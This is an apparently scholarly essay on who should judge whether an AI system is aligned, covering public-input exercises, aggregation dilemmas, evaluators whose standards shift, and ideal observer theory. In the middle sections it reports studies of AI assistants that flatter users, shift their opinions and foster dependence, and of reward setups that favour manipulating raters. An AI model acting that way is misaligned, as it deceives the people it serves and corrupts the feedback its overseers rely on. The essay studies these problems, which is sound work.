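Members of the public usually know less about the subject than experts do and less about the request than users do. The case for asking them is that widely used AI systems affect people who never agreed to be affected.

Anthropic tried an early version of this in Collective Constitutional AI, a method for drawing up a model's principles from public input instead of having the company write them all. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a later and better-documented exercise, compared the views of about 1,000 people with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people's values differ, and explained the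 ranking. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about what the system should be willing to say, for example on politics, sex or conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, which the participants never saw. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI was less likely to change the more fundamental rules.

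The exercise changed a document that guides later training. OpenAI doesn't report training a model on the revised rules and having the same people judge it, so the exercise can't show whether they would accept its outputs more often. The public gave advice but the reviewers decided, so the public wasn't quite the reference evaluator. The reviewers had some good reasons not to simply follow the rankings, since people who judge one political message at a time aren't considering what happens when a system writes a million of them.

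The participants' democratic standing is also open to question, because nobody elected them and people who can't read English had no chance to take part. A representative sample would address the exclusion, but its members would still be unelected.

In a follow-up with the same requests, OpenAI asked people to rate criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and let them add their own. The ratings record how much people care as well as which response they prefer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

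### Three groups and three answers

If no group has the whole claim to authority, an obvious idea is to let several groups vote. Suppose a health chatbot gives three answers:

1. a blunt survival estimate to a cancer patient who asked for one
2. a harmless home remedy with little evidence behind it
3. advice to switch to a cheaper drug with more side effects.

Patients, doctors and members of the public judge each answer, and each group has one vote.

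| Answer | Patients | Doctors | Public | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival estimate | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Home remedy | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| Cheaper drug | reject | accept | accept | accept |

A majority accepts each of the three answers, but no group accepts all three. If these are the only answers the chatbot gives, it is aligned according to the majority but misaligned according to each group. If we had instead asked each group whether it accepts everything the chatbot produces, all three would have said no. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

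Voting shows which answers have majority support and reduces the effect of independent mistakes. But someone has to decide beforehand whether to vote on single answers or on the whole system, who may vote, and whether each group or each person gets a vote. If patients outnumber everyone else and each person has one vote, the pooled verdict is just the patients' verdict. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a minority's judgments of text that especially affects that minority, which is also a defensible rule and can produce different results. Großmann cites Baum and Slavkovik for the point that aggregating preferences doesn't remove such value choices and may only move them elsewhere.

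The votes also leave out people's reasons. The doctors reject the home remedy because it probably doesn't work, and some patients might change their minds if they knew that. The patients reject the cheaper drug because they would have to put up with its side effects, which the doctors already know about. Edelman and colleagues make this complaint about preference data in general. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the data contain both rankings but none of the arguments, so a disagreement that people could have debated looks like a difference of taste.

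RLHF pools verdicts too, although nobody casts a vote. The usual reward model gives each answer a single score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If five labelers in six prefer A, the best-fitting reward scores for A and B differ by ln 5, or about 1.6. They differ by the same amount if every labeler picks A five times in six, so the two situations from the InstructGPT example give the same reward model. Training on that reward model makes the majority's answer even more likely. In the idealized analysis by Shapira and colleagues, training of strength β = 2 multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(2 × ln 5) = 25. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training gives B about 4% of the time afterwards, even when 17% of the labelers prefer B.

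### What a written principle leaves to whoever applies it

One way to make the choice of evaluators matter less is to give them a written standard to apply. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, study how much such a standard still leaves to the evaluators' judgment. They borrow the term "discretion" from law, where judges must apply general principles to cases the principles don't fully decide. In one of their examples, a user feels tired and can't concentrate, and the chatbot is supposed to be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. An annotator who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumors, while one who cares most about not causing anxiety may prefer advice to get more sleep.

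Given a set of principles and two possible responses, Buyl and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, so the annotator has nothing left to decide.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one response and some the other, so the annotator has to rank the principles.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either response, so the principles give no guidance.

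One study applied 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI to two public datasets of human preferences about safe responses, using GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of response pairs. When the principles agreed, the human annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in Peking University's.

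Buyl and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which seems too harsh, because the annotators were not working from this list of principles. For Anthropic's dataset, they had largely followed their own intuitions about what was harmful. The "consensus" also depends on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. When GPT-4o itself served as the annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time on Anthropic's dataset. That gap may partly reflect differences in how the two models interpret the same wording.

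Buyl and colleagues counted how often annotators sided with one principle over another when the two conflicted, and used these counts to rank the principles, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. This method doesn't require judging any annotator's choices to be arbitrary. In Anthropic's dataset, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked near the top, and being helpful and protecting free speech near the bottom, though no principle won every time. The list of principles doesn't include a ranking, so the ranking came entirely from the people who applied it.

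The ranking can change again in training. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly worse than before the training. (The researchers asked the language models which of two responses was better and didn't examine what the models themselves wrote, so this may overstate the problem.)

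OpenAI's public-input exercise has the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges that different readers can produce different rankings from the Model Spec's rule that a model should generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". The 80% figure therefore measures how well the participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's interpretation of the Spec. Another model might have produced a different figure from the same text and participants.

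A definition that refers to "whatever satisfies these principles" still needs an evaluator. The principles usefully narrow the evaluator's choices when there is consensus, but the verdict in cases of conflict depends on who applies them.

### What to do about disagreement

One response is to look for a fair way to choose the evaluator, or the principles the evaluator will apply, rather than for the right evaluator. Gabriel and Keeling, whose work Großmann discusses, take this view. They accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann thinks this is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that we then have to define a fair process, which is also a value judgment.

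I don't want to overstate the objection, a defender might say, because people who disagree about outcomes often do agree about procedures. Voters accept governments they voted against. That is a real advantage of the procedural approach, but it requires actual agreement on a procedure, and the chatbot example shows how hard that may be. Voting on each answer and voting on the whole system both seem fair, and they give opposite verdicts. Anyone who knows how the groups will vote can get either result by choosing the procedure. Nor does a fair vote supply knowledge that the voters lack. (Courts have a different way round the choice, which is to ask what a "reasonable person" would do.)

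Developers could also build a different system for each group and let each group judge its own. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that people can adapt to the preferences of particular groups, and OpenAI already lets users personalize its models within limits. This works well for matters such as tone, where one person's choice hardly affects anyone else. It doesn't help the tenant who receives the landlord's misleading letter, since the landlord's system can be perfectly aligned by landlords' standards. Somebody also has to define the groups, and people within each group will still disagree.

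The remaining option is to keep a single system and report each group's verdict on it separately. The system might be aligned for the patients but misaligned for the pharmacologists. This is the best use of an evaluator-relative definition because it preserves the disagreement between groups, which a pooled verdict hides. A developer could publish how often each group rejected the system's outputs and on which subjects, so that readers could see whether the objections came from the people most affected or the people best informed.

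But a hospital that receives three verdicts on a system still has to decide whether to install it. If it installs the system over the pharmacologists' objections, it has followed the patients' verdict, at least for this decision. The hospital needs a reason for doing so, and "aligned for the patients" is a reason only if the patients were the right people to ask.

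## Evaluators whose standards are changed by the outputs they judge

If the hospital decides that the patients are the right people to ask, it still has to decide when to ask them, because using a health chatbot for a year may change what patients want from it.

Let θ stand for everything about an evaluator E that determines E's verdicts, and let V_θ(o, c) be the verdict E gives in condition θ. While θ stays fixed, a system that E rejects can become aligned for E only by producing different outputs. If the outputs can change θ, the system can also become aligned for E without changing its outputs, because E may come to accept them. "Acceptable to E" then has no fixed reference until someone specifies which θ counts.

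A change of verdict is harmless in this respect if it comes from learning a fact, as when the doctor learns of the drug interaction. Cases in which E comes to want or value something else are harder, though real changes often involve both.

### Two assistants and the users they produce

Suppose a woman who likes to make her own decisions starts asking an AI assistant about money, work and family. One version of the assistant, the *coach*, lays out the considerations, asks what she thinks and leaves the decision to her. Another, the *steward*, tells her what to do and offers to arrange it. After a year with the coach, she would value her own judgment even more. If she had spent that year with the steward instead, she would value not having to make decisions and would find the coach tiresome.

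| Whose standard | Coach | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| The user on the first day | accept | reject |
| The user after a year with the coach | accept | reject |
| The user after a year with the steward | reject | accept |

Each assistant changes its user into someone who approves of it. If the user's final standard counts, both assistants are aligned, even though each user would by then reject the other's assistant. If the initial standard counts, the steward is misaligned, although its own user says after a year that it is aligned.

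That is not enough reason to trust the initial standard, because whether it favors the steward or the coach depends on how the user starts out. If she had started out overwhelmed and wanting somebody else to decide, she would have accepted the steward and rejected the coach on the first day, and the coach would have gained her approval by changing her standard. Anyone who still prefers the coach in that case must have a reason other than which standard came first.

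### Reward functions that depend on the system

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced the formal model that later work builds on. The usual model of a system that acts over time is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of possible states of the world, available actions, probabilities for what follows each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

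Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ to this model for what they call the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can get different scores under different values of θ. An action can change both the world and θ. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

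In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially scores each exposure at −100, but he would score it at +100 once he became a conspiracy theorist. If the system exposes him ten times, the total is −1,000 by his initial standard and +1,000 by his final one. Scoring each exposure by the standard Bob has at that moment gives −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

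All three ways of scoring resemble something developers do. Recommender systems trained on clicks use the standard of the moment. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to scoring by the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over by flattery or by hiding information therefore gets a good score. Developers who train a reward model once and then use it to train a system over long conversations are closer to using the initial standard.

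Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence people. Converting Bob brings no benefit until the third step, so a system that looks only two steps ahead has no incentive to do it. But clickbait brings an immediate benefit, and users lose trust in the recommendations only later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

The numbers also don't show that converting Bob is bad. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with lectures on a subject he finds dull until he has heard a few, and all the scores stayed the same, the same policy would look like education. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that the right standard sometimes can't be identified from the formal structure alone.

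Großmann's "performative target shift" extends the problem from single users to society. The name is modelled on performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. In Großmann's example, widespread interaction with AI systems may gradually make people more accepting of AI agency. This could happen without anyone training a system to cause it, and people would then judge AI systems by norms that those systems had helped create.

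Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to set limits on how. One limit is *reflective endorsement*. Let τ be the whole course of events and θ_T the person's preferences at the end of it. The constraint is

D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl.

In words, the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end, must stay below a set tolerance. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would now prefer some readily available alternative. This constraint rules out assistants that people come to regret, such as one that feeds a compulsion its user later overcomes, but not the steward, whose user regrets nothing. Kanwal and Tran propose further constraints for such cases, including a limit on how far a system may shift a person's preferences.

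### Do outputs really change their judges?

The steward is invented, and real people's standards may be harder to change. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on this with 1,506 Americans. Participants wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided, a second had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text in favour of social media, and a third had one that suggested text against it.

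In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant moved the average answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22), and the critical assistant moved it the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Both effects are small, but participants had spent only a few minutes with the assistant.

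Participants also judged the assistant itself, and 10% of those whose own view matched its slant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. So an assistant that shifts people toward its view may also come to look more balanced to them. This is only an inference from the two results, partly because the researchers asked about participants' earlier opinions after the writing task, when the assistant could already have affected the answers.

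A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in March 2026 and reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The Transmitter adds that neither warning participants beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards prevented the shift.

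Opinions about the death penalty may affect people's standards for judging an assistant, but they aren't such standards themselves. People's opinions bear more directly on those standards when they ask for advice about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI model for eight turns. They randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed what the person had done or one that didn't.

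Participants who used the flattering model were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where most outside readers had blamed the person asking for advice. Their judgments shifted more, and telling them that the advice came from an AI rather than a human didn't weaken the effects.

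Someone who is told "you were in the right" and comes to believe it has a reason to think the advice was good. The answer has helped to create the standard used to judge it. Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair".

The live experiment has limits. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, in which people's views could change. People rated the model only after the conversation, so the ratings don't show whether they would have wanted a flattering adviser beforehand. The experiments also had no neutral condition, since people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The one-point gap therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Perhaps the critical model lowered people's opinion of themselves as much as the flattering one raised it.

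### Criteria that form during grading

Standards can also change without any attempt at persuasion. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine professionals using a tool the researchers had built to help developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The users needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they see outputs.

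*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that experts and lay users revised their criteria while reviewing outputs, though with only nine participants it gives little evidence of how common this is. Some of their earlier concerns became less prominent, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. The paper does not settle whether the criteria had changed or people were just reacting to peculiarities of those outputs. For example, someone who adds "no hashtags" to the list after reading three posts full of hashtags may have disliked them all along.

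Criteria drift is not simply learning. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over successive rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate. They confused correctness with depth, and in one round they found answers with several references more credible.

Drift also makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a system for generating research ideas, tuned to match people's ratings from a first wave. If people's criteria had stayed the same, its second-wave ideas should have scored higher. The researchers had to correct for drift before they could test this, since a change in scores could come from better ideas or from a change in the judges' criteria.

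### Which standard should count?

Four obvious rules would restore a fixed reference: use the standard E had before exposure, use the one E has afterwards, require both to agree, or use the standard E would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues analyse eight candidate objectives, including versions of all four rules, and find that each objective either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The table applies the four rules to simple cases in which the system's influence produces the "after" standard.

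| Case | Before | After | Both | Without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steward, for a user who liked to decide for herself | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| A maths tutor that explains instead of giving answers, for a pupil who hates maths and comes to love it | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| An assistant that pushes a teenager to save money, which he resents but would have come to value anyway | reject | accept | reject | accept |
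| An assistant that encourages Derek to become a poet, his great ambition, although he will hate the life | accept | reject | reject | accept |

(Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit.)

The steward and the maths tutor have identical rows, so any rule that uses only these verdicts must treat them alike. It will either permit the steward or forbid the tutor. Mahran makes the same argument about judges who can't tell two cases apart.

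Judging outputs by the standards E held **before exposure** to them stops the steward from manufacturing its own approval. Großmann's proposal to fix the target in advance is an example of this rule. But it also preserves whatever was wrong with E at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later. The same problem arises for societies. Großmann notes that many people no longer accept views on gender and sexuality that were widespread a few decades ago, and a system fixed to the norms of that time would still enforce them.

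The rule can also forbid honest persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to talk people out of economic views that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. Someone who thinks the consensus is wrong may well reject ChatGPT's answer at first and accept it after three rounds of good arguments. Because of criteria drift, E may also have no initial standard for features of the output that E has never thought about.

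Users could try to enforce their initial standard themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models people who want one thing but linger over another, such as someone who puts on calm music to work and gets distracted by a favourite singer. They can refuse the tempting items to steer an engagement-maximizing algorithm, but only if they look far enough ahead for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. Those who don't are "instead aligned to the algorithm's objective". A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, makes steering much easier. But Shirali assumes that users' real interests stay fixed throughout a session, so the result doesn't cover a user who has stopped wanting to steer.

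**After exposure.** The maths tutor passes, as it should, and so does anyone who has listened to good arguments and changed their mind. The trouble is that the system gets to choose its judge. A test of reflective endorsement right after the conversations in Cheng and colleagues' experiment would probably have favoured the flattering model. Waiting longer might help, since people may think again when a friend stops calling. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when one asks. (Reflection can itself change people's values, which is a separate difficulty.)

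**Agreement of both.** Requiring outputs to be acceptable by both the earlier and later standards protects the earlier self from manipulation and the later self from Derek's fate. It forbids all four cases in the table, including the tutor. Carroll and colleagues' version is stricter because it counts every standard the person *could* come to have, but more lenient because the policy only has to rate at least as highly as doing nothing by each standard, even if none rates it as good. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. This version also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. If some sequence of outputs could turn a patient against vaccines, that possibility can rule out vaccination reminders even if the patient never turns against them.

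**Without the system.** This rule permits changes that would have happened anyway, so it gives the right answer about the teenager. But it rules out the tutor, because the pupil would have gone on hating maths, and it permits Derek's misery, because he would have kept his ambition. The condition isn't neutral either, since a person who doesn't use one assistant may use another, or get advice from friends and advertisers. Kanwal and Tran limit how far preferences may move from such a baseline, and suggest a human tutor as the comparison in education. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for people whose preferences were already heading towards addiction or violence.

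It is also hard to find out what that standard would have been. In Jakesch and colleagues' control group, which had no assistant, about 35% of people called social media good for society, compared with 45% of those with the favourable assistant. This doesn't show which of the 45% would have said something else without it. The definition needs the standard of a particular E, but an experiment gives only an average. If Großmann is right that AI may shift the norms of a whole society, there may eventually be no unexposed group to compare with.

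A more promising amendment is to ask people beforehand about the change itself. Adults enrol in courses and go to therapists because they want to change, and the woman who likes to decide for herself could say on the first day that she wants to stay that way. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score what happens and not the move from one θ to another, but they suggest extending it. Consent would distinguish the steward from an evening class in maths. But it wouldn't help with the schoolchild, who never agreed to the lesson, and it gives a person's earlier self a lot of power over the later one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then one day asks it to order fast food. It isn't obvious that the assistant should follow her earlier instruction.

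The tutor seems to differ from a manipulator in how the change came about. The tutor gave the pupil reasons the pupil could check. Kanwal and Tran have a roughly similar constraint, that a system must not increase the factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It would block the conspiracy theories but not much of the flattery, since "you did what was right for you" contains no fact to check. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so a better rule would have to cover what an answer leaves out.

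Even the steward might satisfy such a rule, if its advice was sound and it never hid the alternatives. One could still think that the woman had lost something by becoming so dependent on it, but that is a claim about her interests, the only target on Gabriel's list that doesn't require anyone's acceptance.

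## Ideal observers and impartial spectators in moral philosophy

If an assistant can turn its user into someone who approves of it, the user's approval is worth about as much as a bribed judge's verdict. Smith observes in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a man who bribes all his judges may win his lawsuit, but even a unanimous decision gives him no assurance that he was in the right. That assurance would require the judgment of someone fair and well informed, whether or not such a person ever sat in the court.

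Philosophers have tried to describe this better judge since the eighteenth century. David Hume described a judge of works of art, and Adam Smith described a judge of conduct. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the idea its best-known modern form.

### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume holds that beauty belongs to the feeling of the person who contemplates a work, not to the work itself. This seems to make every reader's verdict equally good, but Hume thinks it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He argues that some verdicts are better because some people are better equipped to respond. A true judge has five qualities, each of which removes a defect.

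| Quality | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Delicacy | the critic notices only the coarser features of a work |
| Practice | the verdict is confused and hesitant |
| Comparison | the critic admires trivial beauties, having seen nothing better |
| Freedom from prejudice | friendship, enmity or local custom distorts the response |
| Good sense | the critic can't follow the work's design and reasoning |

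For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate sentiment, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He considers such critics rare but real. Practice includes going over the same work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and misses faults. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment would not have qualified, because they had only three minutes to judge each answer.

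Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. In Mahran's terms, the two men could separate wines that the others confused. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but that this would have been harder to prove. Developers can test their own judges similarly, by planting known errors in outputs and seeing who finds them. But this tests only whether a judge notices things, just as finding the key confirmed the hint of leather without settling how much it should count against the wine.

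People may also disagree about who the true judges are. Hume replies that whether a critic has practice or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, so people can argue about it with evidence, even if the critic's verdict is a feeling. He thinks everyone will agree that the five qualities are worth having.

Even true judges needn't agree about everything. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks none of these preferences is mistaken and no standard could decide between them. Correcting a judge's defects therefore removes only some disagreements.

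### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith compares moral correction to the way people allow for distance when judging size. From his desk, a landscape of woods and mountains fills only a small window and looks smaller than the room. To compare the two fairly, he imagines standing equally far from both. Similarly, one's own small losses seem more important than a stranger's ruin, and Smith proposes viewing both as a third person would who has no particular connection with either person.

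This third person is the *impartial spectator*. He imagines himself in the agent's situation and approves of the act if he can share the feelings and motives behind it. Otherwise he disapproves. He therefore judges motives as well as acts. Smith writes that somebody who praises us for a motive we didn't have "applauds not us, but another person". The spectator could judge two identical gifts differently if one came from kindness and the other from vanity, so he is poorly suited to a definition of alignment based only on outputs.

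Impartiality in Smith's sense doesn't require people to treat everyone alike. A man who felt no more at the death of his own father than at the death of somebody else's would earn strong disapproval. The spectator has no personal stake, but he can see why a son would feel more for his own father.

People build up the spectator from experience. Others approve and disapprove of us, so we learn to look at ourselves through their eyes. Then we notice that they are sometimes misinformed or self-interested, and imagine somebody who is neither. But a spectator who grows out of a society may keep its prejudices. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, tries to solve this with two stages. A "societal" spectator applies local standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. In a society of slaveholders, he might weigh the interests of "all concerned" but count only other slaveholders.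 A "universal" spectator counts everyone concerned, and so condemns slavery.

This gives the right result, but better information and less self-interest may not be enough to reach it. A slaveholder who denies that slaves count may think he has already considered everyone who matters. To correct him, we seem to need the premise that slaves count as people in the relevant sense, which looks like a moral premise. Ben-Moshe acknowledges the general worry, which also shaped Firth's definition, that moral assumptions could slip into the description of the judge.

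### Firth's definition

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer", Firth analyses statements that apply an ethical word P, such as "right" or "wrong", to some act or thing x. As Ben-Moshe reports it, the analysis has this form:

> "x is P" means "any ideal observer would react to x in way R under conditions C".

For "right", R might be a feeling of approval. The word "would" makes the statement hypothetical, so it doesn't matter that no ideal observer exists. The description of the observer does matter, and it has six parts. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) discuss each in turn in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*.

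1. *Omniscient about non-ethical facts.* This removes ignorance. The observer knows that fluconazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, and also knows any interaction that no pharmacologist has discovered yet. Firth doesn't limit the observer to the morally relevant facts, because a test of relevance would assume part of what he is trying to define.
2. *Omnipercipient.* The observer can imagine and use all these facts at once. People often know a fact without its having much effect on them. Smith describes a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. More information wouldn't help this man, since he already knows what happened.
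3. *Disinterested.* The observer doesn't favour anyone merely for being that particular person. This removes the bias of the landlord who likes a misleading letter because it is his own rent that he wants.
4. *Dispassionate.* Anger, fear and affection don't sway the observer. People who are afraid of an outcome tend to think it more probable than it is, for example.
5. *Consistent.* The observer doesn't approve of a plan on Monday and reject the same plan on Friday.
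6. *Otherwise normal.* In all other respects the observer is like an average human being. This removes no particular error. It seems to be there to supply the reaction, since a being with unlimited knowledge and no interests or passions might not care what anybody did.

The fourth feature is the hardest to interpret. If the observer's reaction is a feeling of approval, the observer can't lack every emotion, and critics have long complained that Firth leaves too little room for feelings such as compassion. Smith's spectator has to share the agent's feelings to reach a verdict. Firth's observer knows what the agent feels, because that is a non-ethical fact, and can imagine it vividly, but doesn't have to share it. Both might reach the same verdict on a father who wants revenge on his child's killer, but the spectator would do so by finding out how much of the father's anger he could share,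 while the observer would treat the anger as one fact among others.

Firth leaves out ethical knowledge because including it would make the definition circular. If the observer also knew every ethical fact, "x is right" would mean that somebody who knows which acts are right would approve of x. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain what "right" means. A definition of alignment can be circular in the same way. For example, "a plan is aligned if an evaluator who knows which plans are aligned would accept it" doesn't rule out any plan.

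Some critics think Firth's definition is circular. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (Taliaferro 2005) records the charge that impartiality is already a moral ideal, so an impartial observer can't explain what a moral ideal is. Taliaferro replies that philosophers dispute whether impartiality is morally desirable, which suggests it isn't an obvious moral ideal. A simpler answer might be that one can describe an observer with no favourites without using moral words. The definition is then not circular, though choosing this observer over one who favours family or country may still rest on a moral view.

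### Meaning or standard

Firth used an ideal observer to explain what moral words mean. In 1959 Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, used a similar observer mainly as a standard of correctness, which he called the "Qualified Attitude Method". By this standard, a moral judgment is correct if it matches the attitude of a suitably qualified judge, whatever the speaker had in mind.

The claim about meaning is harder to defend. If "right" *means* "any ideal observer would approve", then it is a contradiction to say that every ideal observer would approve of an act that is nevertheless wrong, yet it doesn't sound like one. Taliaferro mentions the reply that people can apparently imagine water that isn't H₂O, although water is H₂O, so sounding coherent may not show much. Someone who replies this way can still hold that rightness and the observer's approval are the same thing, but has to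 give up the claim that anyone who understands the words can tell.

Brandt's use avoids the problem. It also suits alignment better, because engineers who call a system aligned are hardly talking about omniscient observers, but they might accept one as the standard for their verdicts. (Whether the observer's reaction *makes* an act right or only shows that it is right is a further question.)

### Two ideal observers who disagree

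Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers might satisfy all six of Firth's conditions and still react differently. Suppose a cancer patient asks a chatbot for a survival estimate and gets a blunt one. Two ideal observers know exactly how the patient will feel and how they will spend their remaining time. One observer grew up among people who regard bluntness as respectful, the other among people who regard it as cruel. Neither has a personal stake or is swayed by emotion, and either upbringing seems normal enough, so Firth's conditions don't guarantee that the two will agree.

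If ideal observers disagree about an answer, Firth's formula makes it neither right nor wrong. "Any ideal observer" in the formula means every ideal observer, so "the answer is right" is false unless all of them would approve of it, and "the answer is wrong" is false unless all of them would disapprove of it.

Taliaferro denies that there is reason to expect such conflicts. Perhaps many apparent differences of value would disappear if both sides knew everything. The HealthBench physicians agreed more often when nothing was uncertain, but they still sometimes disagreed. Some of that remaining disagreement may be inconsistency, which an ideal observer wouldn't have, so the data don't show whether ideal observers would disagree.

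Thomas Carson accepts that ideal observers may conflict. Ben-Moshe quotes his view that, if they would agree on only some moral issues, the theory falls between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. On this view, there would be a correct answer about the plan that risks a fatal bleed and possibly none about the blunt estimate. This seems the most natural result and is close to what Hume says about Ovid and Horace.

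Brandt suggested a relativist version of the theory, in which different people's moral statements can refer to different observers. He thought this would keep most of what was attractive in Firth's analysis, but it makes genuine disagreement harder to explain. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's original theory as able to explain it. If Ann calls an act right and Ben calls it wrong, Firth's theory takes both claims to be about the same observers, so they can't both be correct. On the relativist version, Ann may be talking about her observer and Ben about his, in which case both claims may be true and the two don't disagree. "Aligned for the patient" and "misaligned for the pharmacologist" are compatible for the same reason.

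One could also add features to the observer, such as a particular upbringing, until only one reaction was possible. But then whoever chose those features would have decided the question about bluntness.

### Could anyone know the verdict?

Firth remarked that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God", so it is hard to see how people could find out what the observer would approve of. Sayre-McCord, in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (1994), presents this worry as one that shaped Hume's moral theory. People can't take up the observer's position, and they can't anticipate its reactions, since they don't know the subtle, long-term effects on which those reactions depend. Two people who sincerely tried to follow the observer would therefore disagree just as they did before. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski adds that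 anyone can try to be impartial, but imagining being omniscient is much harder, and working out how one would then react is harder still.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answers these points. Someone can predict an ideal observer's reaction without sharing its point of view, just as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. The theory gives people a standard without requiring them to imagine being omniscient when they make decisions. They can use whatever methods help them meet it, such as talking to others who notice their prejudices.

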